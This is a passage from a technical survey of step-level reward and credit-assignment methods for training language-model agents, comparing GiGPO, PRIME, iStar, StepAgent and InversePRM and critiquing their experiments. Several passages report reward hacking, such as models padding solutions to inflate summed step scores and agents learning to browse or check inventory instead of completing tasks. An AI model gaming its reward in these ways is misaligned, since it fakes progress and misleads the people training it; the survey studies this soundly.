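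DeepSeek-AI also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, intermediate steps are hard to check, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned reward leads to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward, and retraining the reward model to fix them takes extra computation. DeepSeek-AI found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. It added that its failures don't prove the approach can't work.

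The first reason matters less for agents, because a turn is a natural step. Cheng, Li and colleagues responded directly to the third in *Stop Summation* (2025), tracing most of the hacking to adding up step scores. If every step scores 0.9, a ten-step solution earns 9 and a five-step one earns 4.5, so the model gains by padding. They instead used the lowest remaining step score as the return, which gives the two solutions equal returns. On mathematics problems, their model averaged 49.3% accuracy with process rewards alone, 48.3% with outcomes alone and 53.3% with both. Training on process rewards alone still ended in hacking, but mixing in about a tenth as much verified reward kept training stable for 500 steps.

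Fan and colleagues addressed the second reason by using an outside commercial model, Jev 1.13. After each attempt, it estimates the probability that each turn made progress. Their method standardises these probabilities within the group and adds them to the GRPO advantage. Success rose from 66.3% to 90.0% on ALFWorld and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop. Better credit assignment may not fully explain these gains, because the outside model also contributes knowledge that is not in the outcomes.

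The same study shows that step rewards can easily go wrong. In one test, a rule replaced the outside model and rewarded any valid action that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier one. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, and after 60 iterations it solved 11.4% of tasks, compared with 37.1% for GRPO alone. On WebShop, untrained agents usually buy the wrong product, so the outside model scored purchases low and searches high. Each turn earned only its own score and nothing from later turns, so the agent learned to browse instead of buying. Fan and colleagues fixed this problem by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches.

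### Averaging outcomes over continuations

The most direct way to get step credit from outcomes is to estimate Q by sampling continuations from each turn and taking the fraction that succeed. Suppose the shopping agent succeeds in six of eight continuations after a precise search and three of eight after a vague one, giving estimates of 0.75 and 0.375. The difference has a standard error of about 0.23, so eight continuations per search are barely enough to tell the two apart. Sampling eight continuations from every turn of a 15-turn attempt would add 120 partial attempts.

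*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this kind of labelling takes about ten times as many rollouts as scoring whole responses. With agents, the environment must also be restored to exactly the state it was in, which is simple for a text or a simulator but not for a live website where the agent has already placed an order. Choudhury's AgentPRM reduces the sampling needed by training a model on averaged outcomes, and that model can then score new turns without more rollouts.

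### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, avoids extra rollouts by looking for states that recur in the attempts the agent has already made. Eight attempts at one shopping task will often visit the same results page, and some attempts return to it several times. GiGPO collects all the actions taken on that page and compares what followed:

A_step = (Rₜ − group mean) / F  
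A = A_attempt + ω A_step

Here Rₜ is the discounted return after the action, A_attempt is the usual GRPO advantage for the whole attempt, and ω is a weight, which Feng and colleagues set to 1. F is either the group's standard deviation or 1.

Their example has two attempts that reach the same results page. In the first, the agent opens the second item, which is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In the second, the agent clicks "Next page" and never finds the product. With a discount factor of 0.95 and F = 1, the comparison works out as follows:

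| Action on the results page | Turns from the action to the purchase | Return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the first item | 1 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Open the second item | 3 | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Next page | no successful purchase | 0 | −0.60 |

GRPO would give both clicks in the successful attempt the same credit. GiGPO gives opening the right item more credit than opening the wrong one, but only because of discounting. Opening the wrong item still gets a positive advantage because the agent later recovered.

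In Feng and colleagues' tests with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO raised success from 72.8% to 86.7% on ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 65.0% on WebShop. Fan and colleagues reran both methods and found similar gains, from 66.3% to 86.3% on ALFWorld and from 59.1% to 66.1% on WebShop. GiGPO's comparison adds only about half a second to a six-minute training iteration.

GiGPO needs states to recur. Whole histories never recur after the first turn, so GiGPO matches states by what the environment currently shows. On ALFWorld, more than 65% of these states recurred, partly because untrained agents loop through the same states. However, states that match can call for different actions. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) gives the example of an agent that visits the same countertop twice with empty hands, once after it has found and moved the object it needs.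 If no states recur, as in an open-ended conversation, GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

Later methods refine the grouping or connect the visited states in a graph. For 1.5-billion-parameter agents, Fan and colleagues list HGPO at 92.8% on ALFWorld and 71.5% on WebShop, and GraphGPO reached 88.6% and 73.8% in their own run. *TrajEvolve* (2026) reports 92.2% and 71.9%. Adding the outside model's step scores to GraphGPO gave the best result in Fan and colleagues' comparison, 94.0% and 75.9%.

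### Implicit step rewards

Another family of methods trains a second language model on outcomes and reads step rewards from its probabilities. Cui and colleagues' PRIME gives the token yₜ, which follows the text y₍<t₎, the reward

r(yₜ) = β log [π_φ(yₜ|y₍<t₎) / π_ref(yₜ|y₍<t₎)]

where π_ref is a fixed reference model and π_φ starts as a copy of it. PRIME adds up the rewards over a whole response and treats σ(total), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), as the predicted probability that the response is correct. Training π_φ to make these predictions accurate raises the probability of text from correct responses and lowers that of text from incorrect ones. A token earns a positive reward if π_φ makes it more likely than π_ref does.

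Outcomes determine only the totals, so the formula determines how they are divided among tokens. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1 at each point, so π_φ can't raise them all. This has the same effect as setting v to zero everywhere in the family of compatible rewards, and it makes the log-ratio behave like an advantage. *AgentRM* (2025) interprets the log-ratio similarly for agents, writing it as the difference between successive action values.

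Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with outcome-only training by RLOO, a method like GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others. Both runs started from the same SFT model, which averaged 28.8% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. After 240 training steps, the outcome-only model averaged 36.9% and the PRIME model 41.0%. PRIME keeps retraining π_φ on the policy's latest responses, which Cui and colleagues found essential. Extra step labels seem unnecessary, since adding labels from sampled continuations did not improve a reward model of this kind in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*.

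*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that implicit rewards generalise worse to new data than reward models that output a score directly, perhaps because implicit rewards rely on superficial features of individual tokens. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) raises the same concern about token-level rewards. Retraining on fresh responses should reduce the problem during training, but it doesn't make the reward reliable elsewhere.

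Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization*, drop the second model and use the log-ratio of the policy itself to its starting point. For each token, they sum the log-ratios from the start of the response up to that token. This sum equals the reward so far plus the value of the current state, apart from a constant for the task, so the arbitrary part of the reward cancels. They report test accuracy 12.9% higher than GRPO's and 7.2% higher than PRIME's. The reward can only reflect what the policy has already learned from outcomes, so any benefit must come from how the method spreads the credit.

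#### iStar: implicit rewards for agents

Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to agents in a method called iStar. A step is now a whole turn, including the agent's reasoning, and the comparison is with the policy's previous version, π_old:

r(sₜ,aₜ) = β log [π_φ(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ)]

iStar trains π_φ on pairs of attempts at the same task, a better one τ⁺ and a worse one τ⁻, by minimising

−log σ(Σ r over the turns of τ⁺ − Σ r over the turns of τ⁻)

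The sums leave out the environment's text. The term σ(…) is the probability that τ⁺ beats τ⁻ in a standard preference model, where this probability depends on the difference in total reward. The loss requires only a ranking of the attempts, so it also works when a judge scores them and there is no clear success or failure.

If both attempts begin with the same precise search, the reward for that search appears in both sums and cancels, so training on the pair changes only the rewards for the purchases. π_φ can learn about searches only from pairs in which the searches differ.

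The step rewards then become advantages. iStar subtracts the mean of all the step rewards in the group, divides by their standard deviation and adds the result to the advantage for the whole attempt. Take the four shopping attempts that cover every combination of search and purchase, from which GRPO learned nothing about searching. Suppose π_old gives every action a probability of 0.5, and π_φ has learned from other attempts to give 0.6 to the precise search and 0.7 to the right purchase. The step advantages are then:

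| Action | π_φ / π_old | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Precise search | 1.2 | +0.71 |
| Vague search | 0.8 | −0.51 |
| Right purchase | 1.4 | +1.17 |
| Wrong purchase | 0.6 | −1.37 |

The precise search now earns positive credit on average, even though this group contains no evidence for it, because the reward model retains information from earlier attempts.

Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't undo some mistakes. Each figure is an average over three runs with 7-billion-parameter models.

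| Method | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcomes only | 77.4% ± 1.1 | 86.3% ± 0.6 |
| GRPO, outcomes only | 80.1% ± 1.7 | 85.6% ± 2.8 |
| PRIME | 81.5% ± 1.8 | not applicable |
| GiGPO | 84.1% ± 3.9 | 85.9% ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% ± 2.8 | 91.7% ± 1.2 |

The gain over RLOO is 9.1 points on WebShop and 5.4 on VisualSokoban. In a single run of each version on WebShop, iStar also did better with rewards for whole turns (89.1%) than with rewards for tokens (82.0%).

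The third benchmark, SOTOPIA, tests conversations in which the agent has a social goal, and GPT-4o grades the result from 0 to 10. On the hard scenarios, adding iStar to GRPO raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to a copy of itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper describes these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points.

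iStar's result also depends on the weight given to the step advantages. In single runs on WebShop, success was 89.1% with a weight of 1, 79.7% with 0.5 and 78.1% with 2. The outcome-only run in the same set of tests reached 76.6%, so a poor choice of weight would have removed most of the gain.

### Learning from ranked attempts

*A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (Yang, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) inferred step rewards from recorded attempts of mixed quality. Its agents diagnose failures in computer systems, where new attempts are expensive and successful ones are scarce. The study used 819 recorded attempts by agents built on six language models. A judge model scored each diagnosis against the known cause of the failure, and the scores provided a ranking.

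The researchers reduced each record to a small "digital twin" of the task. The state records which components the agent believes are faulty, or how far apart they are in the system, and the action is the component it examines next. They then trained a small neural network to give each state-action pair a reward, so that higher-ranked attempts had higher total rewards. The loss has the same form as iStar's, but the reward can be any function of the state and action, not only a log-ratio.

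Ranking provides information that demonstrations lack because it includes attempts that went badly. Ranking by results would put the right purchase first for the shopping expert who makes right and wrong purchases equally often after a vague search. Ranking also shows which of an expert's habits matter, since a habit equally common in good and bad attempts doesn't help explain the ranking. A reward learned from rankings can favour behaviour better than any recorded attempt, whereas matching an expert's behaviour can at best reach the expert's level.

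A ranking still constrains only the total rewards. The digital twin helps divide these totals among the steps because different attempts share states, and a shared state must have the same reward in every attempt. This depends on the chosen states capturing everything relevant, which Yang, Lozano and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation.

A policy over the digital twin, learned from the inferred rewards, guided the language model by suggesting components to examine, removing unpromising ones or changing their order. The language model itself was not trained. On six test failures, agents guided by the inferred rewards had the best average ranks. Agents guided by a policy trained on a final score or by behaviour cloning often performed similarly to the unguided agent.

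This is encouraging for inferred rewards, but the selected inferred reward was based on more information than the final score. The final-score policy was trained only on whether the agent found the root cause, while the ranking behind the inferred reward also reflected how well the agent traced the spread of the failure. Some of the advantage may therefore come from this extra information rather than from rewarding each step.

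### Conditions for a fair comparison

Expert data can help a great deal even without step rewards. DeepSeek-AI trained one 32-billion-parameter model with more than 10,000 steps of outcome-based reinforcement learning and another by SFT on data from DeepSeek-R1. The SFT model did significantly better on every benchmark. The right baseline for an inferred reward is therefore SFT on the same demonstrations followed by outcome-only training. If the method with step rewards also uses outcome scores or an outside judge, its gain over that baseline includes whatever those sources add.

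Both agents should have the same budget of turns in the environment, including any used to train the reward model. Matching the number of training iterations isn't enough, because attempts differ in length. In Fan and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, the agent with step credit used over a third fewer turns than the GRPO agent in the same number of iterations, because it finished tasks sooner. Methods that sample continuations, by contrast, use extra turns that the iteration count may not include.

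**Compute and tuning.** A second language model takes time and memory, so results should also be compared at equal compute. This is difficult when baseline figures are copied from other papers. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its GRPO and GiGPO figures from Feng and colleagues, but trains its own small ALFWorld agent for 300 updates and reports the version from update 275. Fan and colleagues trained all their agents for 150 updates. Tuning should be matched just as carefully, because iStar's result depended heavily on one weight. *AdaStep* (2026) leaves GiGPO's step weight at 1 without tuning it, which is fair only if the new method is tuned no more than GiGPO.

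**Random seeds.** Reinforcement learning is noisy, so each method needs several training runs. Evaluating one trained agent several times measures only the noise in the evaluation. If two methods each have three runs with the spread that *SHARPO* found for GRPO on ALFWorld, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 6.4 points, and even a 10-point gain could be chance. By the same calculation, iStar's lead over RLOO on WebShop is 9.1 points with a standard error of 1.7, and its lead over GiGPO is 2.4 points with a standard error of 2.8.

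## Agent experiments with a discriminator at each step (StepAgent)

StepAgent was one of the first methods to train a language-model agent on step rewards inferred from demonstrations. Deng and colleagues released it in November 2024 and presented it at the 2025 Web Conference. They compared it with SFT, outcome-only training and methods that compare whole trajectories, and it scored highest on all seven datasets, typically by about two points. However, the experiment meant to isolate the effect of the step reward has a serious flaw.

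### The algorithm

StepAgent begins with an agent that has already been through SFT on the demonstrations. Each training iteration then works as follows:

1. Cut every expert trajectory after each action, so that a trajectory of n turns gives n practice situations.
2. Show the agent everything that came before the expert's action, and let it write its own next turn, with a short piece of reasoning before the action.
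3. Pair the agent's turn with the expert's turn from the same situation.
4. Update the agent using the pairs.

ALFWorld has 3,321 demonstrations averaging 10.1 turns each, which provide about 33,500 practice situations. Because the environment never carries out the agent's turn, training needs no live website or simulator, and the agent can practise many situations in parallel. To keep these advantages, Deng and colleagues left outcome scores out of the standard method, since collecting them means playing each attempt through to the end.

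StepAgent has two variants, which differ in how they use the pairs. The implicit variant applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. If â is the expert's turn and a is the agent's, the loss is

−log σ(β log [π(â|s) / π_ref(â|s)] − β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)])

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the agent. At the start, π and π_ref are equal, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Training reduces it by making the expert's turn more likely relative to the agent's. If the two turns are identical, the terms cancel and the agent learns nothing. If they contain the same click but word the reasoning differently, the loss still treats the agent's version as worse.

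The inverse variant is the IRL method. It trains a discriminator on the two sets of turns, as GAIL does, and uses the discriminator's score as the reward for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Because both turns come from the same situation, the best discriminator depends only on how likely each party was to write them:

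D*(s,a) = π(a|s) / (π(a|s) + π_expert(a|s))

A high D here means that a turn probably came from the agent. The published algorithm gives the reward as log D, which would reward the agent for turns that look like its own. In the earlier shopping example, the expert searches precisely 90% of the time and the agent 50%. D is therefore 0.36 for the precise search and 0.83 for the vague one. The corresponding values of log D are −1.03 and −0.18, so the agent would learn to search vaguely. Elsewhere in the paper, the objective is the average of −log D, which favours the precise search. The trained agents did improve, so the reward in the algorithm is probably a misprint.

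StepAgent treats each practice turn separately, so a turn's reward doesn't account for what happens later. Ignoring later rewards can do harm when step rewards include arbitrary potentials, but it does little here because the ideal score compares two probabilities in the same situation. Potential shaping doesn't affect either probability.

### A shopping example

Deng and colleagues illustrate the method with a WebShop customer who wants a bundle of crackers, spicy beef and cheese. It must be shelf-stable, keto and gluten-free, and cost less than $40. The expert searches for the bundle, opens a "Spicy Beef Backpacking Bundle" priced at $14.49, selects the spicy flavour instead of the original, and buys it.

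On the results page, the agent opens a different listing from the expert's, but in its reasoning it calls that listing by the name of the expert's product. On the product page, it notes that it should check whether the bundle is keto and gluten-free, then clicks "buy now" without checking or choosing a flavour. StepAgent pairs each of these turns with the expert's, so the agent gets a separate correction for each mistake.

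The second mistake happens on the product page that the expert opened. StepAgent never shows the agent the page for the listing the agent chose, so the agent can't practise noticing that it chose the wrong listing and going back.

### The methods compared

Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, the datasets include Mind2Web, which covers tasks on many websites, and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science experiments. The other three, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, contain questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The average demonstration length ranges from 4.9 turns on WebShop to 14.4 on ScienceWorld. For the question-answering datasets, Deng and colleagues used GPT-4 as the expert and kept only the trajectories that reached the right answer.

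The StepAgent experiments trained two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Every method started from the same SFT agent, so none had the advantage of being the only one to see the demonstrations. The outcome-only baseline was PPO with the environment's final score as its reward. Two of the other baselines, SPIN and ETO, help show what StepAgent adds.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN for ordinary question answering and instruction following. After SFT, the model writes its own responses to the training prompts. A new version of the model then learns to prefer the human responses over the generated ones, using a loss of the same form as DPO, and the process repeats. SPIN needs no scores or human preferences. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on a set of standard benchmarks from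 58.14 to 63.16, while further SFT on the same data produced no lasting gain. StepAgent's implicit variant is essentially SPIN applied to one turn at a time.

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, designed ETO for agents. The SFT agent attempts each training task once, and the environment scores the result. ETO pairs the attempt with the expert's trajectory for the same task. If their scores are equal, it discards the pair. Otherwise, it uses DPO to make the higher-scoring trajectory more likely. ETO therefore uses both demonstrations and outcomes, but compares only whole trajectories. In one WebShop example, the SFT agent did not select a colour option and scored 0.5, while the ETO agent selected it and scored 1.

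### Results

These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Dataset | SFT | PPO, outcomes only | DPO | SPIN | ETO | StepAgent, implicit | StepAgent, inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 62.6 | 63.2 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| Mind2Web | 50.3 | 51.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 54.0 | 55.8 | 55.9 |
| ScienceWorld | 54.5 | 55.0 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 63.6 | 64.1 |
| ALFWorld | 67.8 | 67.9 | 70.3 | 71.9 | 73.4 | 75.5 | 76.1 |
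| HotpotQA | 33.0 | 33.2 | 35.1 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 38.1 | 37.8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.5 | 48.9 | 49.4 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| MuSiQue | 30.6 | 30.4 | 31.6 | 31.9 | 32.3 | 34.4 | 34.1 |

The WebShop and ScienceWorld figures are average final scores, not the share of tasks solved, so they aren't comparable with the WebShop success rates in the previous section. For example, one of Song and colleagues' agents averaged 67.4 on WebShop but fully satisfied only 37.5% of the instructions.

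The inverse variant beat ETO on every dataset with both models, by 1.2 to 3.2 points. The consistency matters because each difference is small given the size of the test sets. ALFWorld has 134 test tasks, so the 2.7-point lead there amounts to fewer than four tasks.

It's also unclear how Deng and colleagues calculated the ALFWorld scores. If an agent either solves or fails each of 134 tasks, one evaluation can give 73.1% or 73.9%, but not the 73.4% in the table. Most of the paper's other ALFWorld scores couldn't come from a single evaluation either. They could be averages over several runs, but the paper describes only a test-set average with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Without the number of runs or the spread of their scores, it's hard to tell how much of a two-point lead is noise.

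The discriminator seems to contribute little. On average, the inverse variant beat the implicit one by only 0.2 points with Llama-3-8B and 0.1 with Mistral-7B. Most of StepAgent's advantage therefore comes from comparing the agent with the expert at each turn, which doesn't require a separately trained reward.

SPIN is the natural baseline for measuring the effect of comparing turns, since it applies the same kind of loss to whole trajectories and uses no outcomes. The implicit variant beat it by an average of 2.7 points with Llama-3-8B and 3.1 with Mistral-7B, which is probably the paper's best evidence for turn-level training. However, Deng and colleagues describe their SPIN baseline as adding the agent's successful trajectories to the expert data, whereas the original method trains the model to reject its own outputs. If they ran the version they describe, the two methods differ in more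 than whether they compare turns or whole trajectories.

Comparing individual turns doesn't always help. Song and colleagues had already tried it in a version of ETO. The agent followed the expert's actions up to some turn, then finished the task itself, and the final score decided whether its action at that turn was better or worse than the expert's. This version scored only 8.3 on WebShop, compared with 63.1 for SFT and 67.4 for ordinary ETO. With a tenth of the learning rate and a stronger penalty for moving away from the original agent, it scored 62.8, still no better than SFT.

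Song and colleagues suspected that final scores were a poor measure of individual actions, because a good click followed by a mistake would count as a bad one. StepAgent avoids this error by always preferring the expert's turn, but this also penalises alternatives that are just as good. Its learning rate was also half the one that led to the collapse, so the labels may not be the only reason it worked.

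### The reward ablation

To find out how much the step reward matters, Deng and colleagues report the inverse variant with three types of reward, using Llama-3-8B:

| Reward | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 65.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 35.2 |
| Step reward only | 67.6 | 64.1 | 76.1 | 37.8 |
| Both | 68.0 | 64.8 | 76.2 | 38.9 |

Taken at face value, the table shows that step rewards are more useful than outcomes and that outcomes add little once an agent has step rewards. Adding the final score raises results by an average of 0.5 points across all seven datasets.

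But the "final score only" row matches ETO's scores in the main results to the last decimal place on all seven datasets. Two separate training methods would be very unlikely to match this closely, so the row is probably a copy of the ETO results. ETO differs from the inverse variant in much more than its reward. It uses DPO instead of PPO, compares whole trajectories, and has no discriminator.

The numbers differ again in the discussion of the ablation, where removing the step reward reportedly lowers the WebShop score from 68.0 to 67.2 and the ScienceWorld score from 64.8 to 63.6. The lower figures match those of the implicit variant, which uses no final score.

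Replacing the discriminator's reward with the final score and keeping PPO would give something very close to the outcome-only PPO baseline. There are therefore three candidates for the missing result, and the apparent benefit of the step reward depends heavily on which one is right:

| Source of the "final score only" figure | WebShop | ScienceWorld | Lead of the step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the ablation (same as implicit variant) | 67.2 | 63.6 | 0.4 and 0.5 |
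| Ablation table (same as ETO) | 65.7 | 62.5 | 1.9 and 1.6 |
| Outcome-only PPO baseline | 63.2 | 55.0 | 4.4 and 9.1 |

The PPO baseline is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, but it is imperfect because PPO learns only from final scores after SFT, while StepAgent continues to use the expert's turns. Some of StepAgent's lead may come from making more use of the demonstrations rather than from having a reward at each step.

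### The strength of the baselines

Outcome-only PPO barely improved on SFT. With Llama-3-8B, it gained 0.1 points on ALFWorld and 0.6 on WebShop, and did slightly worse than SFT on two of the question-answering datasets. In Song and colleagues' experiments, PPO lowered performance on ALFWorld's unfamiliar tasks from 67.2% to 29.1%, which they attributed to unstable training with an all-or-nothing score.

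These results are better evidence about early attempts to apply PPO to agents than about the limits of outcome rewards. Feng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter GRPO agent later reached 77.6% on ALFWorld without demonstrations, although it used a different base model and training setup. StepAgent, at 76.1%, might not beat SFT followed by a well-tuned outcome-only method.

ETO is a stronger baseline, but its scores vary a great deal between papers. With Mistral-7B, Song and colleagues' SFT agent scored 60.1 on WebShop and 52.2 on ScienceWorld, almost the same as Deng and colleagues' 60.1 and 52.0. The ETO agents trained from those similar starting points differed much more:

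| Mistral-7B agent | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| ETO, as run by Deng and colleagues | 64.1 | 56.5 |
| ETO, as run by Song and colleagues | 66.2 | 62.5 |
| StepAgent, inverse | 66.5 | 59.7 |

Against the original ETO results, StepAgent's lead shrinks to 0.3 points on WebShop, and it falls 2.8 points behind on ScienceWorld. This suggests that the ETO baseline in the StepAgent paper could have been stronger. It doesn't prove that ETO is better, because the two groups may have used different versions of Mistral-7B or different settings.

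With Llama-3-8B, the discrepancy is reversed. *Divide and Conquer* (2025), which introduces a hierarchical agent called GLIDER, reports that ETO scores 64.2 on ALFWorld's unfamiliar tasks and 52.3 on ScienceWorld's, compared with 73.4 and 62.5 in Deng and colleagues' results. *Divide and Conquer* trained a small set of added weights instead of the full model, which may explain part of the gap. ETO's score can differ by about ten points between implementations, which is several times StepAgent's lead.

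### Mistakes outside the expert's path

Deng and colleagues offer a proof that the agent's occupancy measure comes close to the expert's after several iterations. They assume the loss is bounded and changes smoothly, so that gradient descent reaches a local minimum. They then argue that reducing the loss also reduces the distance between the two occupancy measures.

The proof doesn't quite describe the algorithm. GAIL compares the expert's demonstrations with the agent's own attempts, but StepAgent takes every situation from the demonstrations. It can therefore compare what the expert and the agent would do on the expert's path, but it can't measure how often the agent leaves that path or what it does afterwards. If the agent matched the expert perfectly at every turn, it would never leave the path, and the occupancy measures would match too. But if it made a wrong move on 5% of turns, about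 40% of ten-turn attempts would include at least one, and the agent would have no training for the situations that followed.

The assumptions are also doubtful. The discriminator's loss contains a logarithm that makes it unbounded as D approaches zero, unless something keeps D away from zero. A local minimum may not be close to the expert. Training two networks against each other also isn't ordinary gradient descent on one fixed loss.

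StepAgent therefore has the same limitation as SFT, but it may still lead the agent to make fewer mistakes. SFT penalises the agent for giving the expert's turn a low probability. The discriminator also penalises the agent for writing turns that the expert would be unlikely to write. This could help a small model that can't copy the expert exactly, by making it less likely to leave the expert's path.

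GLIDER's results suggest that experience outside the expert's path is valuable. In one stage of training, GLIDER learns action values from a fixed set of trajectories with rewards. It scored 29.7 on ScienceWorld's unfamiliar tasks when this stage used only expert demonstrations, 36.0 with only mediocre attempts, and 68.3 with two mediocre attempts for every expert demonstration. *Divide and Conquer* attributes the difference to the wider range of situations in the mixture. StepAgent's practice turns add new actions to the demonstrations, but no new situations.

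### Longer training and later work

On WebShop, StepAgent's implicit variant peaked after three training iterations and its inverse variant after seven, and both got worse with further training. Deng and colleagues suggest that as the agent improves, its turns become too similar to the expert's to provide a useful contrast. In the inverse variant, this would push the discriminator's output towards 0.5 for all turns, leaving a reward that is mostly noise.

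Overfitting is another possible cause, since every iteration reuses the same demonstrations. Song and colleagues gave this explanation for a similar decline in ETO, whose performance fell after two iterations on WebShop and ScienceWorld. On ALFWorld, ETO fell below the SFT agent after the second iteration. StepAgent's performance improved when the agent wrote up to three practice turns for each situation, but more turns brought no further gain.

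Because of this decline, it matters when training stops. Deng and colleagues list no validation set for WebShop, so if they used these results to decide when to stop, they picked the iteration that scored best on the test tasks. That would make StepAgent's WebShop score somewhat too high.

Deng and colleagues last revised the preprint on 9 December 2024. That version still contains the duplicated ETO row, and its public record lists no correction. No one appears to have independently replicated StepAgent. *Divide and Conquer* tests its agent on ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, with ETO but not StepAgent as a baseline.

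## Agent experiments with an inferred value for each turn (InversePRM)

StepAgent never carries out the agent's own turns, so it can't train the agent on the situations that follow a mistake. InversePRM can, because the agent attempts whole tasks and the method uses demonstrations to learn a value for every turn, including the turn's later consequences. Choudhury published it in February 2025 together with AgentPRM, which learns the same kind of value from final scores. Both methods train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on ALFWorld from the same starting point. The InversePRM agent was nine points ahead after one round of training, but the two agents were level after the second.

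### Values from outcomes: AgentPRM

AgentPRM repeats three stages:

1. The current agent attempts the training tasks, several times each. For every turn a in a situation s, AgentPRM averages the discounted final scores of all the attempts that passed through that pair, and rescales the averages to lie between 0 and 1. The result, Q̂(s,a), estimates how well the agent does after that turn.
2. A second language model learns to predict these averages by minimising −[Q̂ log Q + (1 − Q̂) log(1 − Q)], which is smallest when Q equals Q̂.
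3. The agent learns to write turns with a high Q, with a penalty for moving away from the previous round's agent.

For the third stage, Choudhury used online DPO. The agent writes alternative turns in the same situation, the value model picks the better one, and DPO makes that one more likely. The penalty discourages the new agent from moving far from the previous round's agent, because the value model was trained only on the previous agent's attempts and its scores become less reliable as the new agent's turns differ from them.

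The value model can also help at test time. In best-of-N selection, the agent writes N candidate turns and carries out the one with the highest Q.

### Values from demonstrations: InversePRM

InversePRM keeps the third stage but needs no final scores for the other two. It uses the value equation to write a step reward as a difference between values, much as IQ-Learn does:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[Q(s′,a′)]

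Here a′ is the turn that the current agent would write in the next state s′. Each round builds Q as follows:

1. The expert's transitions, each consisting of a state, a turn and the next state, form the positive examples.
2. The current agent attempts the tasks, and its transitions join a pool of negative examples that also holds the attempts from all earlier rounds.
3. For every transition in both sets, the current agent writes a new next turn a′.
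4. A classifier learns to separate the two sets, using the difference Δ = Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′) as its score.

The loss is

L = −E_expert[log σ(Δ)] − E_pool[log(1 − σ(Δ))]

The published version has a plus sign before the second term, which is an error. The paper describes ordinary classification, with expert transitions labelled 1 and the agent's labelled 0, but minimising the published version would raise Δ for both, so the classifier would never learn to tell them apart.

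The shopping example shows how Q depends on later turns. Suppose the expert makes a precise search 90% of the time, and buys the right sneakers 90% of the time after a precise search and half the time after a vague one. The untrained agent makes every choice at random. With γ = 1, the ideal step reward for a choice is the log of the ratio of the share of expert attempts that contain it to the share of agent attempts that do.

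| Choice | Expert's share | Agent's share | Step reward | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise search | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.59 | +0.66 |
| Vague search | 0.10 | 0.50 | −1.61 | −3.22 |
| Right purchase after a precise search | 0.81 | 0.25 | +1.18 | +1.18 |
| Wrong purchase after a precise search | 0.09 | 0.25 | −1.02 | −1.02 |
| Either purchase after a vague search | 0.05 | 0.25 | −1.61 | −1.61 |

The Q of a search is its own reward plus the average Q of the purchases this agent would make next. A vague search loses points because the expert rarely makes it, and more because it leads to a page the expert rarely sees. The searches therefore differ by 3.88 in Q, compared with 2.20 in step reward. InversePRM only approximates these values because it uses one sampled next turn instead of the average.

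Rewriting the next turns makes Q reflect how the agent being trained would continue. If a′ were the expert's own next turn, Q would measure how well things go when the expert takes over. A turn that sets up a difficult manoeuvre would then score well even if the agent always failed to carry it out.

GAIL's reward vanishes when the agent catches up with the expert, but a reward based on the growing pool does not, because the pool still includes the agent's earlier attempts. Suppose the agent searched precisely 50% of the time in its first round of attempts and 90% in its second, like the expert. If both rounds contribute equally, the pool's rate is 70%. A precise search still earns log(0.9/0.7) = +0.25 and a vague one log(0.1/0.3) = −1.10. Old mistakes stay penalised after the agent has stopped making them, so the reward can push the agent beyond the expert's rate of precise searches.

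Choudhury had earlier criticised getting rewards from differences in Q, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023). Their objection was that Q depends on how the environment responds, so such methods use data to learn the environment's behaviour and then subtract it out, which can add errors. The objection has less force against InversePRM, because its agent trains on Q itself and never needs the subtracted reward.

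### Comparing turns in the same situation

Demonstrations don't determine the potentials in a step reward, but this doesn't affect InversePRM's training. A potential adds the same amount to Q for every turn the agent could write in a given situation, and online DPO depends only on which of two such turns has the higher Q. Best-of-N selection is unaffected for the same reason.

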